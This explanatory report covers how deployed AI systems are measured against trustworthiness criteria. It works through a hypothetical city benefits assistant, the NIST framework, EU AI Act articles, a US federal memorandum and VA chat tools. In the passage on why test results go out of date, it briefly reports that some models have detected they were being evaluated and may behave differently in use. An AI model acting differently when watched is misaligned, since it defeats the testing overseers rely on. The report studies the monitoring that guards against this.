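# Measuring deployed AI systems against trustworthiness criteria

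## What it means to measure an AI system in use

Measuring an AI system in use means computing defined quantities from records of its real work, on a set schedule or continuously, and comparing each quantity with a limit set beforehand. This usually involves both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Both increasingly face measurement requirements, which are rules in laws, standards or contracts that call for observed results about a system's performance. Yet most evaluation of AI systems still happens before release, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes.

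A city council may want its AI system to be reliable and fair, but these qualities are hard to measure, partly because neither word names a quantity that anyone could compute.

### From a broad quality to a limit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. As a hypothetical example, a city, the deployer, runs an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits in 100,000 conversations a month. An outside company, the provider, supplies the assistant and its language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce new text.

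| Characteristic | Meaning, in short | What it could mean for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | It gives correct eligibility answers |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | It directs a resident in crisis to emergency help |
| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected events, or degrades gracefully | No trick question makes it reveal another resident's data |
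| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Residents know that a machine is answering and where to contest the answer |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | It names the benefit rule behind each answer |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | It collects no more personal detail than the question needs |
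| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Keeps harmful bias and discrimination in check | Its answers are as good in Spanish as in English |

The left-hand column lists trustworthiness characteristics, which are broad qualities that people could ask of any AI system. A characteristic becomes a criterion when somebody states it for one system and one use, as in the right-hand column. "Gives correct eligibility answers" is a criterion. People can argue about whether the assistant meets it, but it isn't a number. To get a number, the city needs a metric, a quantity that stands for the criterion and is computed from records by a fixed rule. Here the metric is the share of cases in which the assistant gave a materially wrong eligibility answer. The limit is the value beyond which the criterion counts as not met, and the city has set it at 2%.

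The word "materially" matters in that sentence because a wrong income ceiling could make a resident lose a benefit, while a misspelt street name would probably harm nobody. The 2% limit is also less strict than it sounds. If every conversation counted as a case, the assistant could give 2,000 materially wrong answers a month and stay within it. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and there seems to be no alternative, since no calculation shows that 2% is tolerable and 3% is not.

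Each step from characteristic to limit leaves something out. The assistant could stay under the 2% limit for a year while leaking personal data, or while making nearly all its mistakes in one language. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, recommends asking of any measurement what claim it supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions. The city's 2% metric supports a claim about eligibility answers, but a claim about privacy would need its own criterion and metric.

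The list of seven criteria may change. NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), partly because the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### Testing, incident reports and audits

Software teams have monitored their live systems for decades, mostly for outages, slow responses and error messages, but this catches fewer problems than it used to. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality deteriorates. Ongoing measurement therefore has to examine the content of the answers. The benefits assistant, for example, could reply to every resident within two seconds,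 in good grammar, and be wrong about housing support all week with no errors in the server logs.

Testing before release examines content, but under conditions the tester controls and on questions the tester chose. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls such tests valuable but inherently limited, because they leave out the variety of real use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of its AI Risk Management Framework that sets out what organisations should do, recommends testing both before deployment and regularly during operation.

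Incident reporting, a field in its own right, starts with a harm or malfunction that somebody noticed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", drew more than 400 participants to discuss attacks on such systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Incident reports are indispensable for learning what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. Suppose 40 residents complain in a month about wrong answers from the benefits assistant. The city then knows of 40 failures but not how many others there were, since a resident who received a plausible wrong answer may never find out. Under some assumptions, complaints can show whether a system is getting better or worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) used support tickets this way to study an AI agent that conducts live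 job interviews. Interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which agreed with the improvement in human reviewers' scores. The paper drew no conclusion from the tickets about the size of the improvement, because users' readiness to complain can change too.

An audit differs from monitoring mainly in who carries it out and how often. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines an algorithmic audit as a measurement of a system's output against a normative standard by someone other than the system's maker, and describes its result as a dated claim. But the boundary between auditing and monitoring is not settled. One participant in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list it as an open question. In practice the two depend on each other, since an annual auditor has little to examine unless the deployer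 has been measuring and keeping records between audits.

### Why a good test result goes out of date

Suppose the benefits assistant passed a thorough test in January, giving materially wrong answers to 1.2% of the questions. By summer, the system and the people using it may have changed so much that this figure no longer applies.

The questions people ask a system may change. When a factory closes, for example, people who have never claimed anything start asking about unemployment support. The correct answers may also change. If the council raises an income ceiling in July, an answer that was right in June can become wrong. Both are examples of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. Inputs can drift quickly. At the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied, software and engineering roles rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May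 2026, and the share of applicants who came by referral fell from 79% for April job postings to 44% for August ones.

The model may also have changed without any action by the deployer. Facchini had language models act as investors. Each read a startup's pitch and decided whether to fund it and how much to invest, while only the founder's gender, origin and university varied. The study ran this exercise three times over 13 months, in 248,400 calls. The first round, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four fifths of its earlier level. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it serves a model while the name still refers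 to that model, from product drift, in which the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Notice periods ranged from zero to six months.

The preference for elite graduates did, however, appear in every model and every round of that study, so an old audit would still have been right about the direction of the bias. It would have been wrong about the size, which is what matters when checking a limit such as 2%. The same-name comparison relies on a single surviving model, so it is good evidence that such changes happen but weak evidence of how large they usually are.

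Other researchers have also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that the provider could point to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Asking the provider for a frozen version reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model that its vendor documents as a fixed snapshot, yet one component of the bias it studied halved while a related component held steady. The vendor had reserved the right to change the systems around the model, such as request routing and safety filters.

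Even when the model, the machinery and the public stay the same, two identical questions can get different answers, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites, the same version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Those models are now outdated, and inconsistency isn't the same as error. Still, variation of that size would be at least as large as the city's entire 2% allowance, so running a set of test questions once gives only one of a range of possible scores.

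*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that users adapt to a system's outputs and find uses for it that nobody intended. Its example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down within a day in 2016 after users steered it into posting abuse. Residents of the invented city will do milder things that a test-writer could also miss, such as pasting in a whole rejection letter or asking on behalf of a parent in another town. Models may also behave differently in use than in testing, since Rao and colleagues note that some have detected that they were being evaluated.

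Zhang and Esposito offer one of the few estimates of how long a result stays valid. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews by the agent, in 14 batches. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, the researchers found that reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Reliability also changed between the firm's logged releases, when the firm had recorded no changes. At that pace, within about five weeks the uncertainty about the agent's current reliability grows as large as the largest difference they saw around any release. They warn that the estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden steps, and it concerns only one product. Still, it suggests that the result of a yearly test could be out of date for most of the year.

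### What it takes to know the error rate

To compute its metric, the city needs a reference label for each answer under review, in addition to the conversations themselves. The label is the accepted correct answer, which is used to judge whether the system's answer was wrong. A benefits officer might supply it by working through the resident's question under the rules in force that day.

No office could check 100,000 conversations a month by hand. One alternative is an automatic checker, often a model judge, which is an AI model that scores another system's outputs. Two figures describe how good a checker is: sensitivity, the share of bad outputs it flags, and specificity, the share of good outputs it passes. A checker that flags 80 of every 100 wrong answers and passes 95 of every 100 correct ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

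The other way is to have people check a random sample, so the result depends partly on chance. If officers review 500 conversations and find 10 materially wrong, the error rate in the sample is 2%, but the rate across the whole month is probably different. A confidence interval gives the range of true values compatible with a sample at a stated confidence level. For 10 errors in 500, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so the assistant could be well within its limit or well over it.

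Evaluators can change too, whether they are machines or people. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes how a model judge can shift when its developer updates the underlying model or someone revises its scoring guide, so monitoring has to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system. Human reviewers caused a similar problem in the interview study. Two reviewers scoring the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the raw scores flattened and hid almost all of the agent's improvement.

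### What NIST found about the state of practice

NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the closest thing to an official survey of how well organisations can measure AI systems in use. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

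The sorting produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, which includes the city's 2% limit. Operational monitoring covers infrastructure and consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of the system's interactions with people, and security monitoring covers its exposure to attack and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers broad downstream effects on human flourishing. These categories do not match the seven characteristics one to one. Fairness, for instance, has no category of its own, and the report places a participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others under large-scale impacts.

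Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools, and one said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". This is partly because metrics depend heavily on how a system is used, which makes general-purpose tools hard to build. For example, a rule for scoring answers about benefits doesn't help a hospital. Participants also wanted baselines that record how well a system performed at the start, and agreed thresholds for how far it may depart from them before somebody intervenes. Good reference data were also scarce, and one paper in the review describes reference labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or unavailable. Without a baseline or labels, drift is difficult to detect, which the report also lists as a barrier.

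People mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality but struggled with how to measure it. For compliance, the main open issue was what to monitor for.

This evidence is testimony from practitioners, recorded in near-verbatim notes, and the literature review stopped at June 2025. The NIST team did not test any monitoring methods, so the report can show that experts lack confidence in the available tools but not how well the tools work. More recent evidence suggests that hardly anyone knows how well they work. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in November 2026, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of those include no formal evaluation of it, 24 report evaluations offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine report one in live production. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI systems like the benefits assistant, where much of it consists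 of vendors' claims. A city that buys a monitoring product for its assistant would be wise to test it first on conversations that its own benefits officers have already labelled.

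## What laws and standards require to be measured

Whether the city must measure its assistant depends on where the city is and what it has signed. Standards are voluntary, though an organisation can adopt them on its own or accept them in a contract. The European Union's AI Act is law, but most of its measurement duties start in December 2027 or later. In the United States, a White House memorandum already binds federal agencies, but not cities. None of these texts sets a numerical limit like the city's 2%; they leave that to others. They also differ in whether they require an observed result or only a plan for obtaining one.

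### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI RMF sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST phrases each entry as an outcome, a description of how things stand in an organisation that has done the work. Four entries in the Measure function matter most for systems in use:

- Under Measure 1.1, the organisation picks metrics for the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure.
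- Under Measure 2.3, it measures performance, in numbers or in words, and demonstrates it in conditions similar to those of real use.
- Under Measure 2.4, it monitors how the system functions and behaves in production.
- Under Measure 3, it has mechanisms for tracking known risks over time.

A thorough January test on realistic benefits questions would meet much of Measure 2.3 but none of Measure 2.4. NIST also expects performance assessments to include measures of uncertainty. A city that followed this advice would publish a confidence interval with its error rate.

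A companion guide, the Playbook, is more concrete. Its chapter on this function, NIST's *Measure*, suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for performance, plan how to correct a system that falls outside them, and compare performance before and after deployment. It also suggests that they list the metrics they considered but did not use, and explain why any risk is left unmeasured. The Playbook leaves each organisation to decide how often to measure, based on the system's purpose. For the benefits assistant, it might be sensible to measure every month and again whenever the council changes a benefit rule.

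NIST will update the Playbook once it finishes revising the framework. A city that writes "Measure 2.4" into a contract should therefore name the 2023 version or copy out the wording.

The other voluntary text is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and customers can insist on the certificate. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure and when to analyse the results. The organisation must also keep documented evidence of the results and evaluate how well the management system is performing.

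That leaves a lot of room, because the evaluation covers the management system rather than any particular AI product. Under clause 9.1 alone, a provider could report how many staff had finished their training and how fast it had closed complaints, if it had decided to measure those things. An annex to the standard includes a control on monitoring AI systems in operation, but an organisation can exclude that control if it justifies the exclusion in writing. A certificate therefore shows the city that its provider measures something and keeps the results. The city would still have to ask what the provider measures and to see the figures.

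### Who must measure what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's measurement duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services as examples. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

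If the invented city were in the EU, it would be debatable whether its assistant counted as high-risk. A system that decided benefit claims would seem clearly high-risk because it would control access to essential services, but one that only answers questions is harder to classify. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final ones are due by August 2027. For the rest of this discussion, we assume that the assistant counts as high-risk.

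Its provider would first have to state how accurate it is. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold, but the provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. If the instructions promised that eligibility answers would be materially wrong in at most 1.5% of cases, the city and the regulator could compare later results with that figure. However, a provider has an incentive to choose a cautious figure or an easy metric. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers thought the existing ones were inadequate.

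The AI Act partly clarifies what to measure by defining performance as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A provider that tracked only whether its assistant was online would therefore not be measuring performance as the Act defines it. But the provider writes the statement of intended purpose, so it has some control over what counts as success.

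The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically over its whole lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for other systems, so it doesn't expressly require the benefits assistant to log the text of its answers, although it is hard to see how anyone could monitor wrong answers without that text.

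Article 72 is the Act's clearest requirement for measured results, and it applies to the provider. According to *Chapter IX* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the amended Act, the provider must set up a post-market monitoring system, which covers everything a provider does to learn from a product in use and spot any need for correction. This system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the product's lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the product still complies with the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the article sets no interval for it. The word "actively" probably rules out waiting for complaints, which could not show whether the assistant was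 still as accurate as stated in its instructions.

The deployer's duties are lighter than the provider's. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* text, a deployer must monitor the system based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules, and police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

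The provider has to evaluate performance, but the city may hold the conversations, and only the city employs benefits officers who could identify wrong answers. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide. The city has to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use, but this duty requires little if the instructions do not explain how to check answers. A contract would have to settle who draws the sample of conversations, who labels it and who sees the results.

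Short storage periods could also prevent a reviewer from comparing one January with the next. A deployer must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If six months was an appropriate period, the city could follow this rule and still have deleted every log from before June when a reviewer arrived in December.

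### What the 2026 amendment changed

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 15 and 26. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The reasons given in its preamble are the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points when the amendment appeared.

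The amendment also loosened the rules on the monitoring plan, on which a provider must base its monitoring. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding template with a list of elements every plan had to include. The new version requires it to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and the preamble describes that template as voluntary. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. They will have three months between the guidance and the first deadline for high-risk systems.

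In the copy of the article at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the repealed third paragraph follows the new one without a break, so the repealed binding template and its 2026 deadline look like current law.

According to the preamble, the change lets providers tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. This helps because a template that suited an X-ray reader would probably suit a benefits assistant badly. But two providers of similar assistants may report quite different things, and a city choosing between them would then have little basis for comparison.

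It is less clear when Article 72 itself starts to apply. The article is in Chapter IX, and the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, a limit that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also stresses. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore dates the duty from 2 August 2026. That is correct going by the dates alone, but the postponed part of Chapter III contains both the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements against which a provider must evaluate its product. If a regulator asked a provider today for its Article 72 results, the provider could reply that there was nothing yet to comply with.

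Operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new Chapter III date generally come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date may go on selling identical ones. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

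A city that had its assistant running in November 2027 could therefore, in principle, wait almost three more years. But few assistants will keep the same design for that long, because the models behind them can become unavailable within about a year, as most of those in Facchini's audit did. A provider that had to replace the language model in its product would find it difficult to argue that nothing significant had changed.

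Products under Annex I may get further relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those areas it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include the duties on logs and accuracy, but not Article 26 or Article 72. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, including ones that reflect Article 72. The amendment also gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to check for bias.

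Supervision will sometimes be split. If the company that supplies the assistant had also developed its language model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the city.

### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is a binding memorandum, M-25-21, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It directs US executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, to apply minimum risk management practices to high-impact AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when in use. It does not cover national security systems.

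Under Vought's memorandum, when high-impact AI does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies. The agency cannot carry out this plan without measuring performance. If it cannot reduce the risk properly, it must stop using the AI permanently. For procured AI, the memorandum only encourages agencies to track and evaluate performance where practicable. It also creates no rights for the public, so a citizen who received a wrong answer could not rely on the memorandum.

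Federal agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to put the required practices in place for high-impact AI uses or terminate the uses that lacked them. The practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for adverse impacts, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and a way for users to give feedback, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The news outlet asked 28 agencies what they had done.

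Of the agencies for which FedScoop gives numbers, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its one high-impact use. The departments of Transportation, Commerce (which includes NIST), Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories.

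An agency's statement is not enough to show that safeguards are in place. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring protocols for that use as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI systems. The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot tools at one laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices required for high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well have been correct, because an office assistant is not an obvious danger to the public. But they show that agencies can choose which systems they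 have to monitor by deciding which ones are high-impact. Agencies can also waive the practices if compliance would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, but FedScoop found very few waivers.

FedScoop compared statements with inventories but did not test any monitoring. A completed field in the Veterans Affairs inventory shows that the department reports having a practice, but it does not give the colonoscopy tool's error rate. Short notice is an unlikely explanation for the slow progress. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on largely similar practices since March 2024, when the previous administration issued its own memorandum.

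### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is at an earlier stage. In 2025 it asked the public how to measure and evaluate the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. The American Hospital Association responded on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, also responded, according to its *AI Resources*.

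A year later, ECRI had a contract to help the FDA develop a way of evaluating AI devices over time in the places where clinicians use them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, announced the contract at a conference in Las Vegas on November 18, 2026. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. It has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports.

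The contract suggests that a regulator with long experience of devices still considers the method unsettled, but it does not itself require manufacturers or hospitals to measure anything. All the details come from Schabacker, who did not give the contract's value, the timetable or the names of the hospitals, so it is too early to judge how much the project will deliver.

Schabacker also gave an example of how having a safeguard in place can provide little information about how well it works. A hospital may require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI system has interpreted, but the clinician may only glance at it, and the hospital has to audit these checks to learn how often clinicians catch serious errors.

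### Duties to write and duties to observe

The table below separates what each law or standard requires people to write from what it requires them to observe or keep. An organisation could write all the required documents without looking at any of its AI system's outputs, so a document alone cannot meet a duty to produce results.

| Text | Who is bound | What they must write | What they must observe or keep | Status in December 2026 |
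|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF, Measure function | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Chosen metrics, and any risks left unmeasured | Performance in realistic conditions, behaviour in production, and risks over time | Voluntary, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.1 | Organisations that seek certification or accept it by contract | Decisions on what to measure, how and when | Documented results, and an evaluation of the management system | Voluntary |
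| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | No plan | Automatic event logs over the system's lifetime | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use | Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | No monitoring plan, but reports of risks and serious incidents | The system's operation, with logs for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
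| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | A monitoring plan, in the technical documentation | Performance data throughout the system's lifetime, with analysis | Applicable since August 2026, but with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Impact assessments, and a plan to stop using AI that underperforms | Tests before deployment, and adverse impacts in use | Binding, with a deadline that passed in April 2026 |
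| FDA contract with ECRI | ECRI only | A framework for evaluating devices | Device performance in hospitals, as part of developing the framework | Announced in November 2026 |

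## Why a written policy does not meet a measurement requirement

Suppose a reviewer asks the city to show that at most 2% of its assistant's eligibility answers are materially wrong, and the city hands over its AI policy. The policy commits the city to accurate answers, sets the 2% limit and makes the head of the benefits office responsible for keeping to it. Even if the policy is sincere and well drafted, it cannot show how many answers were wrong, because the city wrote it before the assistant answered any questions, and the text would be the same whether 1% of them were wrong or 10%.

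### How much a document can prove

Statisticians express the strength of evidence for a claim as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reviewer updates their belief by multiplying their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Of every 100 cities whose assistants meet the limit, 95 might have an AI policy, compared with 90 of every 100 whose assistants miss it. These numbers are invented, but they allow for the likelihood that careful organisations are a little better at both writing policies and running systems. The ratio is 95 to 90, or about 1.06, so a reviewer who thought the city had a 50% chance of meeting its limit would raise that to about 51% after reading the policy.

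The true ratio could be below 1, since some organisations write a policy only after something has gone wrong. A law that requires all organisations to have a policy pushes the ratio closer to 1, because careless organisations then write one too.

Now suppose that benefits officers check a random sample of 753 answers and find 8 materially wrong, which is about 1.1%. To see how strongly this favours a true error rate of 1% over one of 4%, compare how likely each rate is to produce exactly that result:

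(0.01 ÷ 0.04)⁸ × (0.99 ÷ 0.96)⁷⁴⁵ ≈ 138,000

Each of the 8 wrong answers is four times more likely if the true rate is 4% than if it is 1%, so together they favour 4% by about 65,500 to 1. Each of the 745 acceptable answers is only about 3% more likely if the true rate is 1%, but there are so many that together they favour 1% by about 9 billion to 1. Overall, the sample favours 1% by about 138,000 to 1.

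The same sample is much weaker evidence when the two rates are close, though it still provides far more than the policy does. The sample favours 1% over 2% by only about 7.5 to 1, so the city could rule out a terrible month more confidently than a borderline one.

The sample could also have embarrassed the city, which reading the policy could not have done. If the officers had found 30 wrong answers, the result would have favoured an error rate of 4% over one of 1% by about 250 million to 1.

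### Design evidence and operating evidence

Auditors faced this problem long before anyone asked them about AI. A company that handles other firms' data often commissions a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls, meaning the rules and procedures meant to keep its service in order. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the controls can concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

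In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, management describes the company's system, and the auditor gives an opinion on that description and on whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on how effectively the controls operated during a set period, as AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains. Type 1 reports therefore provide evidence that a suitable control exists (design evidence), and Type 2 reports add evidence that the control worked over a period (operating evidence).

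The Cloud Security Alliance gives an example of the extra work a Type 2 report requires. If a company has a rule that people who leave lose their access to its computers, the auditor samples the people who left during the period and checks the company's ticketing system to confirm that somebody revoked each one's access and documented doing so. According to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a guide by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, auditors also do field work on a sample of days spread across the period. The guide adds that a Type 1 report cannot attest to effectiveness.

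The city's AI policy is design evidence. If the policy requires officers to check a sample of answers every month, an auditor looking for operating evidence might pick four months of the year and ask to see the samples, the scores and the names of the officers who did the checks.

Even that might not answer the reviewer's question. The officers could check their sample on time every month and find 4% of the answers wrong each time. An auditor could then correctly report that the checks had operated as designed, although the assistant was making twice as many errors as the city allowed. To judge the 2% limit, the reviewer needs the scores as well as proof that the checks took place. If the city's provider offers a Type 2 report, the city should find out which controls the auditor tested, because a clean result on staff access is not evidence about the accuracy of eligibility answers.

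### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system, had written guidance on AI but very little evidence of how its AI systems worked in practice. In July 2023 it issued a bulletin on generative AI (AI that creates new text or images). The bulletin warned of risks to veterans' privacy and safety and recommended clear guidance and guardrails. A directive from the same year had already given the VA's National Center for Patient Safety a role in overseeing its patient safety programmes.

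VA also gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and authorised both for use with patient information. A clinician can paste in case details, ask for a summary or a draft note, and copy the result into the patient's record. The VA Office of Inspector General examined this practice in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026).

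The inspectors found that VA had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. As a rough substitute, they looked at activity on two internal discussion sites, one of which had 10,997 active users in 90 days. They also read 135 prompts, or instructions to the AI, that staff had shared with colleagues. Seventy-nine were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes.

VA also could not tell which medical records contained text written by AI, so nobody could sample those records and check them. The only error rates in the review come from an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation, and VA's own rates could be higher or lower. That study found hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) at a rate of 1.5% and classed 44% of them as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected.

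The inspectors then searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. AI errors may still have been reported, because the system had no category for AI and a safety manager could easily have filed one under whatever happened to the patient. The inspectors had already warned in a January memo, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that there was no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

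The White House memorandum on high-impact AI did require monitoring. VA applied this requirement to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts notes. VA did not class the two chat tools as high-impact, even though most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for similar work. VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools compose new text instead of finding existing pages, and that text may end up in a medical record.

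VA often used the high-impact label, applying it to 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The memorandum also gave VA's leaders some support, since it tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements as well as to manage risks.

After the January memo, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about patient care. That rule is sensible, but it does not show how often a busy clinician signs a draft that contains a false statement.

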